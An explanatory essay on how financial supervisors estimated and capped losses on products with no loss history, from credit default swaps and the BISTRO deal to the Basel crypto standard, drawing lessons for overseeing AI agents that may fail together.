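# How financial supervisors handled innovations with no precedent, and what this teaches about overseeing AI agents

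## What does it mean for a product to have no precedent?

Financial supervisors are public bodies that oversee banks, insurers and markets and can demand changes from them. They work under laws passed by legislators and detailed rules written by rule-writers, who are sometimes in the same agency. Most of the products and activities they oversee are familiar, such as home loans, car loans, share trading and life insurance. Occasionally, though, firms start to sell or do something for which nobody has a record of losses. Since the 1990s this has happened with credit derivatives, securitised mortgages, high-frequency trading and crypto products, and each time supervisors had to act, or decide not to, before they knew how likely losses were. The same difficulty now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a chain of actions with little or no human approval of each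 step.

### How supervisors judge a familiar risk

The Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and bank supervisors, publishes a set of core principles on what a bank supervisor should be able to do. The supervisor licenses banks, collects regular figures from them and sends inspectors to check the figures. Banks must give notice before they make any substantive change in their activities. If the supervisor judges a practice unsafe, it can order corrections, restrict the business, withhold approval of new activities, bar individuals from banking or, in the last resort, revoke the licence. It need not wait for a loss. On paper, then, a bank supervisor can stop a new product before it has cost anyone a cent, and the hard part is knowing whether stopping it is justified. (Outside banking the powers are patchier, and several of the products in this history grew up partly outside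 banks.)

That judgement is close to routine for car loans because they have a long loss history, which is a record of how often and how badly a product has failed. The New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, publishes the share of car-loan balances that become at least 90 days late, as an annual rate. In the first two quarters of 2025 and of 2026, the rate stayed between 2.93% and 3.00%. Nobody can say which borrowers will stop paying, but the share hardly moves. When *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) reported that more car loans were slipping into early delinquency, readers could judge the news against decades of figures. Not all familiar products are this steady. The same rate for student loans fell from 12.88% to 7.83% in the year to mid-2026.

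A bank turns such a history into a forecast by multiplying three numbers: the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, the share of the debt the bank fails to recover, and the amount outstanding at default. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in car loans, 3% of that amount defaults in a year, and the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan after selling the car. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.40 × $1 billion, or $12 million, which the bank can build into its interest rate. To cover worse-than-average years, supervisors set a capital requirement, which is the amount of loss-absorbing funds a bank must hold against its exposures.

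Banks that want to use their own estimates for this purpose must show where the numbers come from. Under the Basel Committee's rules, the data must span at least five years and include a representative mix of good and bad years. The loans in the data, and the lending standards behind them, must be comparable with those of the bank's current loans. The bank also adds a margin of caution to its estimate, which must be larger when the data are worse. Supervisors examine the models as well as the data, and US authorities issued guidance on this in 2026.

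### Risk, uncertainty and the reference class

The past car loans in this calculation form a reference class, the set of similar past cases used to estimate a probability. Choosing one takes judgement even for ordinary products. A loan to a 23-year-old for a used electric car could be compared with all car loans, with loans to people under 25, or with loans on used electric cars, and each class may have a different default rate. The narrower classes are more similar to the loan but contain fewer cases.

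Some decisions have no good class of similar cases to compare them with. The economist Frank Knight built a theory of business profit on this point in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people know the spread of outcomes in a group of cases, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. The throw of a die is the purest case of risk. Fire insurance is a rougher one because no two buildings are quite alike, but an insurer with thousands of them can count how many burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces uncertainty, with only an estimate and a sense of how good it is.

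Knight did not think the line was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, so Knight wrote that "it is always possible to form classes if the bars are let down". This is as much a warning as a comfort for supervisors, because someone can always produce a reference class for a new product, and an estimate based on it, by defining similarity loosely enough.

The distinction between measurable and unmeasurable odds matters to supervisors because they oversee many firms that hold the same product, often valued with similar models. A mistake about the product's odds is therefore a mistake at all of those firms at once. Knight conceded in the same book that the distinction makes no practical difference to a person facing a single isolated decision, who has to act on a best guess either way, but supervisors are rarely in that position.

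### Three ways to lack a history

The Basel data rules are about loans, but they also work as a rough test of which products lack a history. A product can fail this test because it is too new, because the old cases are not comparable with the new ones, or because the record contains no bad years.

Credit default swaps were a new kind of product. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. It resembles insurance, except that the buyer need not have lent the borrower anything. When US supervisors issued guidance on credit derivatives in 1996, the market was only a few years old. There was plenty of data on how often companies default, but no record of how often the sellers of this protection would themselves fail to pay, or of what would happen if a large seller did.

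High-frequency trading is an old activity at a new speed. Dealers have always quoted prices to buyers and sellers and earned the small gap between them. High-frequency traders do this too, among other things, using computers that place and withdraw orders within fractions of a second. There were many past dealing errors to study, but the size of those losses depended on a colleague being able to interrupt a human dealer after a few bad trades. A change in scale can cause the same problem, because a contract that is harmless when a few specialists hold it may have different effects when every large bank does.

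Securitised mortgages had a large record, but mostly from good years. Securitisation means pooling loans and selling claims on the pool's payments. The seller usually divides the pool into tranches, which take losses in a set order, so the safety of the top tranche depends on borrowers not all defaulting together. Before 2007 the US data covered millions of mortgages, but mostly from a period of rising house prices, when a borrower in trouble could sell the house or refinance. The lack of data from bad years is probably the easiest of the three gaps to overlook, because an analyst with ten years of low losses can calculate an average, find a trend and fit a model, and so may not realise, as an analyst with no data would, that something is missing.

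Crypto products mix these cases. Their value depends on digital tokens. A network of computers records these tokens on a shared ledger, which takes the place of a bank's or depository's books. The tokens date only from 2009, but many of the products firms have built on them, such as funds and futures contracts, are old forms. A large part of the argument over approving these products was about whether the history of the old forms was much help in judging versions based on the new tokens.

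### Four responses

Supervisors who lacked a loss history have used the same few responses, often in combination. One is to wait, letting the product spread under existing rules while they collect data and perhaps urge firms to be careful. Waiting avoids blocking something useful and eventually produces a loss history. But that history consists of real losses, and the product may have grown very large before the first bad year.

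A small trial can provide some of that knowledge at lower cost. Supervisors call a trial a sandbox when they oversee it and the product is tested with few customers for a limited time. A test with 500 customers will probably reveal software faults, confusing terms and complaints. It is much less likely to reveal failures that come from size, such as a rush to sell, because 500 customers selling together may not move the price.

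Supervisors can also require pre-approval, which means a firm may not sell or use a product until an authority agrees. The opposite is self-certification, in which the firm launches on its own declaration that the product follows the rules. Pre-approval shifts the burden of proof to the firm before any customer has money at stake. But it does not create evidence, so an authority with no record of past losses must either refuse or find another basis for its decision.

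Supervisors can also limit the damage without estimating the odds, as leverage limits do in banking. Under the main capital rules, a bank multiplies each exposure by a percentage, the risk weight, before it works out the requirement. With a risk weight of 20% and a requirement of 8%, a $100 exposure needs $1.60 of capital. If the 20% came from a misleading history, the $1.60 is wrong too. A leverage limit does not use the risk weight, so at the international minimum of 3% the same exposure needs $3 however safe people believe it is. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Basel Committee wrote the need for such a measure into its core principles as a complement to the risk-based rules.

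Markets also have safeguards that don't require a forecast of how often things will go wrong. A circuit breaker automatically halts trading or limits price moves, either across a whole market or in a single security. A kill switch immediately stops the activity of one firm or system. Someone still has to choose the threshold, though, and if it is tight, firms lose business every ordinary day for a benefit that is visible only when something goes wrong.

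### AI-first agent capabilities

The agents now in use are mostly language models running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the system plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. People already did much of the work that these systems do, such as answering customers or writing software. The record of human error in that work is a starting point, though an imperfect one, because language models also fail in ways that people seldom do. Reid and colleagues note, for example, that the models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of an instruction.

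An AI-first agent capability is something AI agents can do that no person or earlier software did in comparable form, so no record of accidents exists for it. For example, ten thousand copies of one agent, working for many different firms, could all act on the same signal at the same moment.

Human accident records do not capture the danger of shared failure, in which many contracts, firms or agents fail at the same time for one common reason. If ten thousand clerks read the same market announcement, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading it, about ten will get it wrong, and practically never more than thirty. Ten thousand identical copies of an agent with the same error rate, all processing each announcement in exactly the same way, would make no errors on 999 announcements out of a thousand and ten thousand errors on the remaining one. The average is still ten errors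 per announcement, so a supervisor working from the human record would get the average right but miss the danger. Knight made the same point about mortality tables a century ago, remarking that "men exactly alike and identically circumstanced would all die at once".

Real agents are not that uniform, because firms give them different instructions and data, and a language model's output is usually somewhat random. People do not act independently either, and bank runs and market panics happened long before computers existed. The true gap is therefore smaller than the calculated one, though it is hard to say by how much.

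Ordinary software also offers a partial precedent, because copies of it already fail together. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many firms at once, but the affected computers mostly just stopped working. An AI agent that misreads a signal can keep selling, paying or instructing other agents, taking steps that no programmer specified in advance. Past outages are therefore a reasonable guide to how agents might fail at the same time, but a poor one to what they would do next. Human mistakes are more useful for predicting those later actions, but less so for predicting simultaneous failure.

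The human record would regain some of its value if a person approved every step, but Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, thought that keeping a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic. Breeden also warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. Trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, according to Breeden, so there are few losses to study. The Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are instead running joint experiments with simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

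## How did supervisors estimate losses that had never happened?

Setting a capital requirement requires a figure for how much a product could lose, even if it has never lost anything. Supervisors and the banks they oversee have arrived at that figure in five main ways. They have borrowed the loss rate of a similar product, calculated the highest loss rate consistent with a record of no losses, inferred a probability from market prices, or asked experts to imagine bad outcomes. Sometimes they have skipped the estimate and set a charge high enough to cover almost any loss. Each method depends on an assumption that a loss history would normally have tested.

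### Borrowing a reference class

The quickest way for a supervisor to deal with an unfamiliar product is to start with the loss rate or capital charge of the most similar familiar product and adjust for any differences that seem important. US supervisors did this in 1996 when they likened selling a credit default swap to issuing a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if its customer does not.

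*Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) reports that banks often matched their own rating grades to those of a rating agency for borrowers that almost never default, such as governments and other banks. Pluto and Tasche, who worked at the Bundesbank, thought this was not enough, because a bank may be right that its grade A borrowers are safer than its grade B borrowers and still have no evidence for the default rate of either.

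The method assumes that whatever makes the new product different has little effect on its losses. This is hard to check in good times if the difference matters only in bad times. The Basel Committee's *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures* (2022), its standard for banks' crypto holdings, addresses this by setting conditions for the comparison. A tokenised bond, whose ownership is recorded on a shared ledger, gets the same capital charge as an ordinary bond only if it gives the holder the same legal rights, including when the issuer is insolvent. It does not qualify if the holder must first convert it into an ordinary bond to get those rights. Checking specific conditions like these is better than relying on a general resemblance, but they cover only the differences that somebody thought of.

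### What a clean record leaves open

A product that has never failed has an observed loss rate of zero, which is useless as an estimate. A statistician can instead work out how high the true rate could be before a clean record becomes surprising. Suppose each of n loans has the same probability p of defaulting within a year, and the defaults are independent. The probability that none of them defaults is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

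(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 loans, the bound is 2.95%. So a bank that sees no defaults among 100 loans in a year can't rule out a default rate about as high as the rate at which US car loans become seriously late. When the number of loans, n, is large, the bound is close to 3/n, so a bank needs about 3,000 loan-years without a default to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

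These calculations assume that loans default independently. If the bank keeps 100 loans for ten years without a default, it has 1,000 loan-years and a bound of 0.30%. But if all the loans would fail together from a single cause, such as a fall in house prices, each year provides only one observation. The bank then has ten observations, and the same record gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%, which is nearly 90 times higher. Making more loans of the same kind doesn't add observations, so a bank would need about 3,000 years without a default to support the 0.1% claim.

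Most loan books lie between these extremes, and Pluto and Tasche proposed a method for them called "most prudent estimation". Their example has 800 borrowers, with 100 in the best grade, A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C. None defaults in the year. The method assumes that the ranking is right, so that grade A is no riskier than B and B is no riskier than C. In the worst case for grade A, it is exactly as risky as the other two, so all 800 borrowers count as evidence about it and its 95% bound is 0.37%. The same reasoning gives grade B a bound of 0.43%, based on 700 borrowers, and grade C a bound of 0.99%, based only on its own 300. Without the ranking, grade A would have only its own 100 borrowers and a bound of 2.95%.

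To allow for borrowers defaulting together, Pluto and Tasche used the model behind the Basel capital formula. The change in the value of a borrower's assets, V, has a part S that all borrowers share and a part ξ of the borrower's own:

V = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

The borrower defaults if V falls below a threshold. The number ρ, called the asset correlation, sets how much the shared part matters, and Pluto and Tasche used 12%, the lowest value in the Basel formula for companies. A clean year is then weaker evidence of safety, because S may simply have been good that year. For grade A, the upper bounds on the yearly default rate are:

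| Confidence level | Independent defaults | Asset correlation of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| 75% | 0.17% | 0.40% |
| 90% | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| 95% | 0.37% | 1.31% |
| 99% | 0.57% | 2.65% |
| 99.9% | 0.86% | 5.29% |

The estimates in the right-hand column range from 0.15% to 5.29%, a 35-fold difference, for the same portfolio and the same single year without defaults. The result therefore depends more on the choice of confidence level than on anything in the data. Pluto and Tasche favoured moderate levels but left the question open, suggesting that supervisors might want to set one level for everyone.

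A longer record helps a great deal if each year provides separate evidence. Five years without defaults lower grade A's 95% bound from 1.31% to 0.16%. This figure depends on how strongly conditions in one year carry over into the next. Pluto and Tasche assumed a weak correlation, partly on a "feeling" that defaults five years apart are nearly independent. That may be reasonable for company loans over an ordinary business cycle, but it would have been a poor assumption for US mortgages before 2007, because their good years all depended on rising house prices.

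In *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Grigutis (2023) calls the method widely used. The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, included a similar idea in its 2013 guidance on banks' rating models. It expected a bank with 20 defaults or fewer, and no reliable outside data, to take its estimate from the upper end of a confidence interval. For unsecured loans to governments, it thought there were too few defaults to estimate recoveries, so it told banks to assume a loss of at least 45% of the debt.

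The Basel Committee went further in December 2017, when it completed its post-crisis reforms. It raised the lowest default probability that a bank may assume for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. (By the arithmetic above, a bank would need about 6,000 independent loan-years without a default to support the 0.05% figure.) It stopped banks from using their own estimates of how much they would lose if a large company or another bank defaulted, though they may still estimate the probability of default. For most shareholdings, it barred banks from using their own models at all.

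### Inferring default rates from prices

Investors who lend to a risky borrower want extra interest, called the spread, on top of the rate for a safe loan. Suppose they want just enough to break even on average. If they recover a share R of the debt after a default, the expected loss per dollar lent is p × (1 − R) a year, and the spread has to match it:

default rate ≈ spread / (1 − recovery)

A 1% spread and a 40% recovery rate imply a default probability of 0.01 / 0.60, or 1.67% a year. A supervisor can use the fee on a credit default swap as the spread, and so update the estimate daily, even for a borrower that has never defaulted. But that borrower's recovery rate is a guess, and the same spread gives 1.25% if the rate is 20% and 2.5% if it is 60%.

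The larger problem is that investors want to do more than break even. Suppose the true default rate is 0.5%. With a 40% recovery, expected losses explain only 0.3 percentage points of the 1% spread. The other 0.7 points compensate investors for the risk of losing money when their other investments are also doing badly, and for holding an asset that may be hard to sell. The formula treats the whole spread as compensation for expected default losses, so its estimate is more than three times the true rate. *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (Hull, Predescu and White, 2005) measured the gap for US corporate bonds. For bonds rated Baa, the lowest investment grade, prices implied a default rate of 2.38% a year, against 0.47% historically. For the safer A grade, the figures were 1.28% and 0.13%.

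A supervisor can't simply subtract this premium for fear, because it varies. It tends to rise in a panic, even for borrowers whose prospects have barely changed, and to shrink in a boom, just when firms may be taking on more risk. Shortly before the 2007–2009 crisis, default protection on most large banks cost well under half a percent of the amount insured per year. Prices also cover only the losses that investors expect to bear themselves, so an expected government rescue makes a bank look safer than it is. And a new product may have no independent price, because dealers may all be using the same model. Many dealers used the Gaussian copula, a formula for how likely borrowers are to default together.

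### Expert scenarios and stress tests

Banks' largest attempt to estimate losses they had never experienced was for operational risk, the risk of loss from fraud, system failures, lawsuits and similar events. The advanced measurement approach in Basel II, the 2004 version of the international capital rules, let banks set their own capital requirement for this risk. A bank had to hold enough capital to cover its losses in all but one year in a thousand, but the rules required only five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach.

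Banks supplemented their own loss records with other banks' losses and the results of scenario workshops. In a workshop, managers might estimate how much a rogue trader could lose in the worst case in 25 years. Analysts typically fitted one curve to the number of losses a year and another to their size, simulated a very large number of years, and found the total loss exceeded in one simulated year out of a thousand.

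The estimate depended heavily on the part of the loss curve beyond the data. Suppose a bank expects a loss of $100 million or more once in ten years, and wants to know how large a once-in-a-thousand-years loss would be. If losses become half as frequent each time their size doubles, the rarer loss is a hundred times larger, or $10 billion. If they become a quarter as frequent, it is ten times larger, or $1 billion. Ten years of records will contain about one loss above $100 million, which isn't enough to tell which curve is right. The managers' scenarios could influence the choice, but the managers had not seen a once-in-a-thousand-years loss either, and their employer benefited from a low figure.

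In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the approach because it was complex and banks' modelling practices varied so widely that their results were hard to compare. The 2017 reforms replaced it with a standard formula that starts from a measure of the bank's income and activity, then adjusts the result for the bank's average losses over ten years. National authorities may leave this adjustment out. The formula doesn't require anyone to extrapolate from past losses to a one-in-a-thousand-year event.

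Even this simpler charge is in dispute. Clancy (2026) reports in *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges* that a US proposal would let banks in the lower two of the four categories for large banks opt out of it. Teixeira Alves (2026) reports in *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas* that the Basel Committee decided in September 2026 to review whether its categories of operational loss are still adequate, with particular attention to cyber risk and AI. The categories matter because nobody will be able to count losses caused by AI systems later if banks file them under general headings such as "system failure".

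In a stress test, the supervisor describes a bad future, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculates what each bank would lose in it, without estimating how likely that future is. The result is only as good as the scenario and the model that turns it into losses. Before the financial crisis, the United States had used a stress test to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed much of the country's mortgage debt. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed a central part of that test and found two faults. The supervisor never updated the model's specification or parameters while the capital rule was in force, and the fall in house prices in the scenario was too mild. Both faults made the test underestimate mortgage losses, and the government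 had to take control of the two companies in September 2008.

### A flat charge: the Basel crypto standard

The last method requires no estimate of losses. The harshest treatment under the Basel crypto standard is a risk weight of 1,250%. Multiplying that by the basic 8% capital requirement gives 100%, so a bank that holds $100 of a token with this weight needs at least $100 of capital. The Committee chose the weight to get this result. If the token becomes worthless, the bank's capital covers the loss, so its depositors lose nothing.

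The standard divides crypto holdings into two groups. Group 1 contains tokenised versions of traditional assets, and stablecoins that meet a set of conditions. (A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and normally backed by a reserve.) Group 1 holdings get charges based on the traditional assets behind them. Group 2 contains everything else, including bitcoin and all other unbacked tokens.

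Group 2 tokens with enough of a market record can qualify for slightly milder treatment, in which hedges partly count. The token's average market value over the past year must be at least $10 billion, with typical daily trading of at least $50 million and at least 100 genuine price observations. The bank's holding must also be linked to a regulated market in one of several specified ways. The bank then takes the larger of its long and short positions and subtracts 65% of the smaller one. If it holds $100 of bitcoin and has sold $100 of bitcoin futures on a regulated exchange, its net position is $35, and it needs $35 of capital instead of $100. An unhedged $100 of bitcoin still needs $100 of capital, because the market record doesn't lower the estimate of what the token itself could lose.

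The charge is harsh, but it does not cover every loss. A bank that sells short $100 of a token loses $200 if the price triples, which is twice the capital it had to hold. The Committee acknowledged that losses on short positions could in theory be unlimited, and left it to supervisors to add a further charge where a bank's positions are large enough.

The standard also caps a bank's Group 2 holdings relative to its Tier 1 capital, the best-quality part of its loss-absorbing funds. These holdings should generally stay below 1% of Tier 1 capital and must not exceed 2%. For a bank with $50 billion of Tier 1 capital, those thresholds are $500 million and $1 billion. If the bank holds $700 million, it gets no credit for hedging the $200 million above the first threshold. If it holds more than $1 billion, it gets no credit for hedging any of it. The cap would limit the damage from ordinary holdings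 even if the Committee were badly wrong about the odds.

The Committee was less strict about the ledgers themselves. It had proposed a small fixed charge on all Group 1 tokens in case the technology failed, but the final text set the charge at zero and let authorities raise it if they observed a weakness. The Committee also dropped a statistical test of how closely a stablecoin's market price had followed its target, and said it would study whether any such test could reliably identify low-risk stablecoins. That caution makes sense, because two years of trading at one dollar is little evidence of how a stablecoin would fare in a run.

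The standard was due to take effect in January 2025. The Basel Committee's *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (2024) tightened the conditions for stablecoins and set a new date of 1 January 2026. In November 2025 the Committee agreed to speed up a review of parts of the standard because of recent developments in crypto markets. The central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee's work endorsed the review in March 2026, according to the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). Teixeira Alves reported that the review was still under way after the Committee's meeting of 28–29 September, with no concrete changes announced.

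Jurisdictions have moved at different speeds to apply the Basel standard on cryptoassets. In the EU, a parliamentary committee backed an interim 1,250% risk weight in January 2023, according to Mondaq's *BCBS standard on prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures*. The EU's 2024 banking law applies that weight to unbacked tokens. Hong Kong brought the standard into force in January 2026, while Singapore postponed it to 2027 at the earliest. By the end of 2025, US authorities had not proposed rules to apply it.

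### Are crude rules better when nobody knows the odds?

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made the best-known case for simple rules in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane argued that supervisors facing uncertainty should also prefer rules of thumb. A complex rule needs many estimates, each slightly wrong, and when the record is short, those estimates partly reflect chance events. A simple rule ignores useful detail, but it depends on fewer estimates that could be wrong.

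A complex method can need a surprisingly long record before it outperforms a simple one. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared mathematically optimised investment portfolios with portfolios that split money equally between all the options. With 25 assets and conditions like those of the US stock market, the optimiser needed about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better.

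Haldane and Madouros also found that, among about a hundred large international banks, simple leverage before the crisis was a better guide to which ones would fail than the ratio based on risk weights. Aikman and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, found much the same in a similar group of banks. In their simulations, simple methods of setting capital requirements sometimes did better than complex ones, especially when data were scarce or extreme losses were relatively common. For products with no loss history, data are scarce and extreme losses are often relatively common too.

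The bank evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because it comes from a single crisis and most of the countries involved had no leverage limit at the time. Banks had managed their risk-weighted ratios for years because supervisors enforced them, but had much less reason to manage their leverage. A simple measure like leverage may predict well partly because banks have had little reason so far to game it.

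Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, gave nearly all company loans the same 100% risk weight in 1988, so a $100 loan needed $8 of capital whether the borrower was strong or weak. Suppose a strong company pays $0.50 a year above the bank's costs and a weak one pays $2. The bank earns 6.25% on its capital from the first loan and 25% from the second, before any defaults. Banks therefore had an incentive to keep risky loans and move safe ones off their books, which they could do through securitisation. They also offered many companies 364-day credit lines, because the unused part of a line of up to a year needed no capital.

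This problem is more serious if the crude rule stands alone. Today, a leverage limit works alongside risk-based requirements, which still make banks hold more capital against risky loans. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) found that European banks constrained by such a limit took slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it. The objection therefore seems correct but fairly minor for leverage limits.

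This criticism is stronger against the crypto standard, because the Committee excludes from Group 1 every asset issued on a permissionless blockchain, a ledger that anyone can help to run. ICBA (2024), the association of US community banks, supported the exclusion, agreeing that banks cannot yet sufficiently control some of the risks. Ledger Insights' *Basel bank crypto rules updated. Permissionless blockchain treated as high risk* objected that the charge would make large tokenisation projects on public blockchains too expensive for banks. In a letter to the Committee about its review, the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE, 2026) called tokenisation a natural evolution of capital markets. All three have commercial interests in the outcome, but the objection about cost is easy to check.

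An ordinary company bond with a 100% weight needs $8 of capital per $100. If the company issues the same bond on a permissionless blockchain, the bank may need $100. The borrower's default risk, which has a long history, is unchanged, so the other $92 is a charge for the ledger alone. The Committee once proposed a fixed charge for the ledgers behind Group 1 tokens that would have come to 20 cents per $100. Public blockchains may well be riskier than the ledgers banks control, but there is no loss record to show that they are 460 times riskier. Banks that find the charge too high will leave the business to firms outside the Basel rules, and bank supervisors will find it harder to collect the missing data from those firms.

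## How were credit derivatives supervised, and what was missed?

US bank supervisors issued their first guidance on credit derivatives in August 1996, when few banks other than dealers used them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, called the products "new and largely untested" in *Credit Derivatives* (1996). Sellers of protection would probably pay out rarely, but the payments could be large. The OCC warned banks that the risk was hard to measure because there were no historical data on defaults or on how likely they were to happen together. However, company defaults were well documented, and only the contracts themselves lacked a record.

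The agencies filled the gap by comparing the swaps to standby letters of credit, which supervisors had long dealt with. The Federal Reserve made this comparison in a supervisory letter, SR 96-17. *Supervisory Guidance for Credit Derivatives* (Ketcha, 1996) gave the same comparison to examiners at the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, which also supervises many banks.

This settled most of what an examiner needed to know. A bank that sold protection on a company's loan had to treat the exposure as if it had made the loan itself, holding capital against the full amount and counting that amount when checking whether it had lent too much to one borrower. A bank that bought protection could replace the borrower's risk weight with the seller's if the protection was virtually complete. A contract that paid only after very heavy losses did not qualify, and one written on a different company's debt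 generally didn't either. Ketcha required a seller to hold capital even if the contract was too weak to reduce the buyer's capital requirement.

The OCC also saw some ways in which the comparison might fail. It advised buyers to choose sellers who were unlikely to get into trouble at the same time as the borrower. It told banks to plan for the cash they would need if a contract ended early or required collateral (cash or securities handed over to guarantee payment). Twelve years later, demands for collateral brought down the largest seller, which this advice had never covered because it was not a bank.

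### How the rules rewarded the trade

Basel I gave loans to companies a 100% risk weight, so a bank had to hold $8 million of capital against a $100 million loan. If another bank from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, guaranteed the loan, the weight fell to 20% and the requirement to $1.6 million.

Suppose the loan earns $500,000 a year above the bank's costs, and protection costs $200,000. Without protection, the bank earns 6.25% on $8 million of capital. Buying protection cuts the bank's income by 40%, to $300,000, but it also reduces the capital to $1.6 million, so the return on capital triples to 18.75%.

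But if the seller is an ordinary bank, it must hold $8 million of its own capital against the borrower. The two banks then hold $9.6 million together, more than before the trade. Total capital falls only if the risk passes to someone who has to hold less capital against it, and the rules gave banks a strong reason to look for such a party.

J.P. Morgan turned this into a large business. Tett (2006), in *The dream machine*, traced the invention to a weekend that a group of the bank's young employees spent in Boca Raton, Florida, about ten years before she wrote. In December 1997 the team completed a deal called BISTRO (Broad Index Secured Trust Offering), which covered $9.7 billion of the bank's loans to 307 companies. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described its terms in the London Review of Books, in a review of *Fool's Gold*, Tett's book about the team.

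The loans stayed on the bank's books, and investors bought $700 million of notes in two tranches. If borrowers defaulted, a small reserve would cover the first losses and the investors would bear the next $700 million. The lower tranche paid 3.75 percentage points more than Libor, a benchmark rate for lending between large banks. The upper tranche had the highest credit rating and paid 0.60 points more than Libor.

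That left $9 billion of loans above the notes with no protection. The bank thought losses would almost certainly never reach that portion, so it saw no point in paying for protection. Tett (2009), in an excerpt from *Fool's Gold*, reported that officials at the OCC and the Federal Reserve liked the idea of banks managing their risks, but worried about how little money backed the deals. They would not relax the 8% requirement until the bank dealt with the remaining risk. AIG, a leading US insurer, agreed to cover it for 0.02% a year, or $1.8 million.

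The treatment of that top layer decided whether the trade was worth doing. Before the deal, the loans needed $776 million of capital. The cash behind the notes removed the requirement on $700 million of loans, and the rest depended on the risk weight (the small reserve is left out here):

| Risk weight on the top $9 billion | Capital needed | Capital saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $720 million | $56 million |
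| 20% | $144 million | $632 million |

The notes covered the layer where losses were most likely, but on their own they saved only $56 million. Nearly all the saving came from the layer that everyone thought was safe.

The Federal Reserve and the OCC set general terms for the 20% weight in November 1999. In their joint guidance (OCC 1999; Federal Reserve SR 99-32), they conceded that the 1988 capital agreement was written without securitisation in mind and that 8% could be too much capital for a loan to a strong company. A bank could apply the 20% weight to a top layer that it kept without a guarantee, if the chance of loss on that layer was extremely low. The bank also had to run demanding stress tests, publish the deal's effect on its capital, and sell notes, the most senior of which had the highest possible rating. Agency staff would judge each deal separately and could raise the requirement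 if the loans deteriorated.

This was a careful answer for loans to large companies. The notes could do badly, however. Asset Securitization Report recorded that in a later J.P. Morgan deal, Bistro 2000-6, a rating agency cut the top notes from AAA to AA- and the lowest to D, its grade for default. Even so, investors had bought $530 million of notes on a $4 billion pool, and the layer above them would lose money only after losses had wiped out all of the notes.

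Banks still use this trade. The Structured Finance Association's *De-Risking Banks through Synthetic Securitization and Credit-Linked Note Issuance* (2024) gives an example in which a bank cuts its capital against a $1 billion pool from $80 million to $21.5 million.

The 1999 conditions did not control who else would take on top layers, how many they would take, or what kind of loans would lie underneath. Banks soon applied the same structure to pools of mortgages, for which there was almost no record of how often defaults happened together. J.P. Morgan's team had doubts about using it for mortgages and did few such deals, but its competitors did many.

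### The dispute over rules, 1998–2000

While bank supervisors were working out capital charges, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, asked whether the wider market needed rules. In 1993 it had exempted many swaps from most of its rules, as long as the parties were sophisticated and negotiated the terms individually. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (May 1998) asked for comments on whether those exemptions still made sense. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties agree on privately instead of trading on an exchange.

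By mid-1997, three common kinds of swap and option covered a notional amount of $28.7 trillion, two and a half times as much as at the end of 1994. Payments are calculated on the notional amount, and the contracts themselves were worth about 3% of it. The CFTC asked about capital, record-keeping, reporting and the use of clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. It said that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

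On the day the CFTC announced the release, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees securities markets, issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns" and questioning whether the CFTC had the authority to act (U.S. Treasury, 1998). They also drafted a law to stop it. According to POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, a White House budget analyst wrote in June 1998 that the draft would block CFTC rules until after the 2000 fiscal year.

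Their legal argument was serious. As the SEC told Congress, the CFTC could regulate swaps this way only if they were futures or commodity options. But the law banned private futures on many company securities, and the CFTC had no power to exempt them. If swaps were futures, some existing contracts, including credit derivatives, might be illegal, and a party losing money could refuse to pay. The CFTC's promise to leave existing contracts alone didn't fully remove that doubt, because a court might decide for itself what a swap was.

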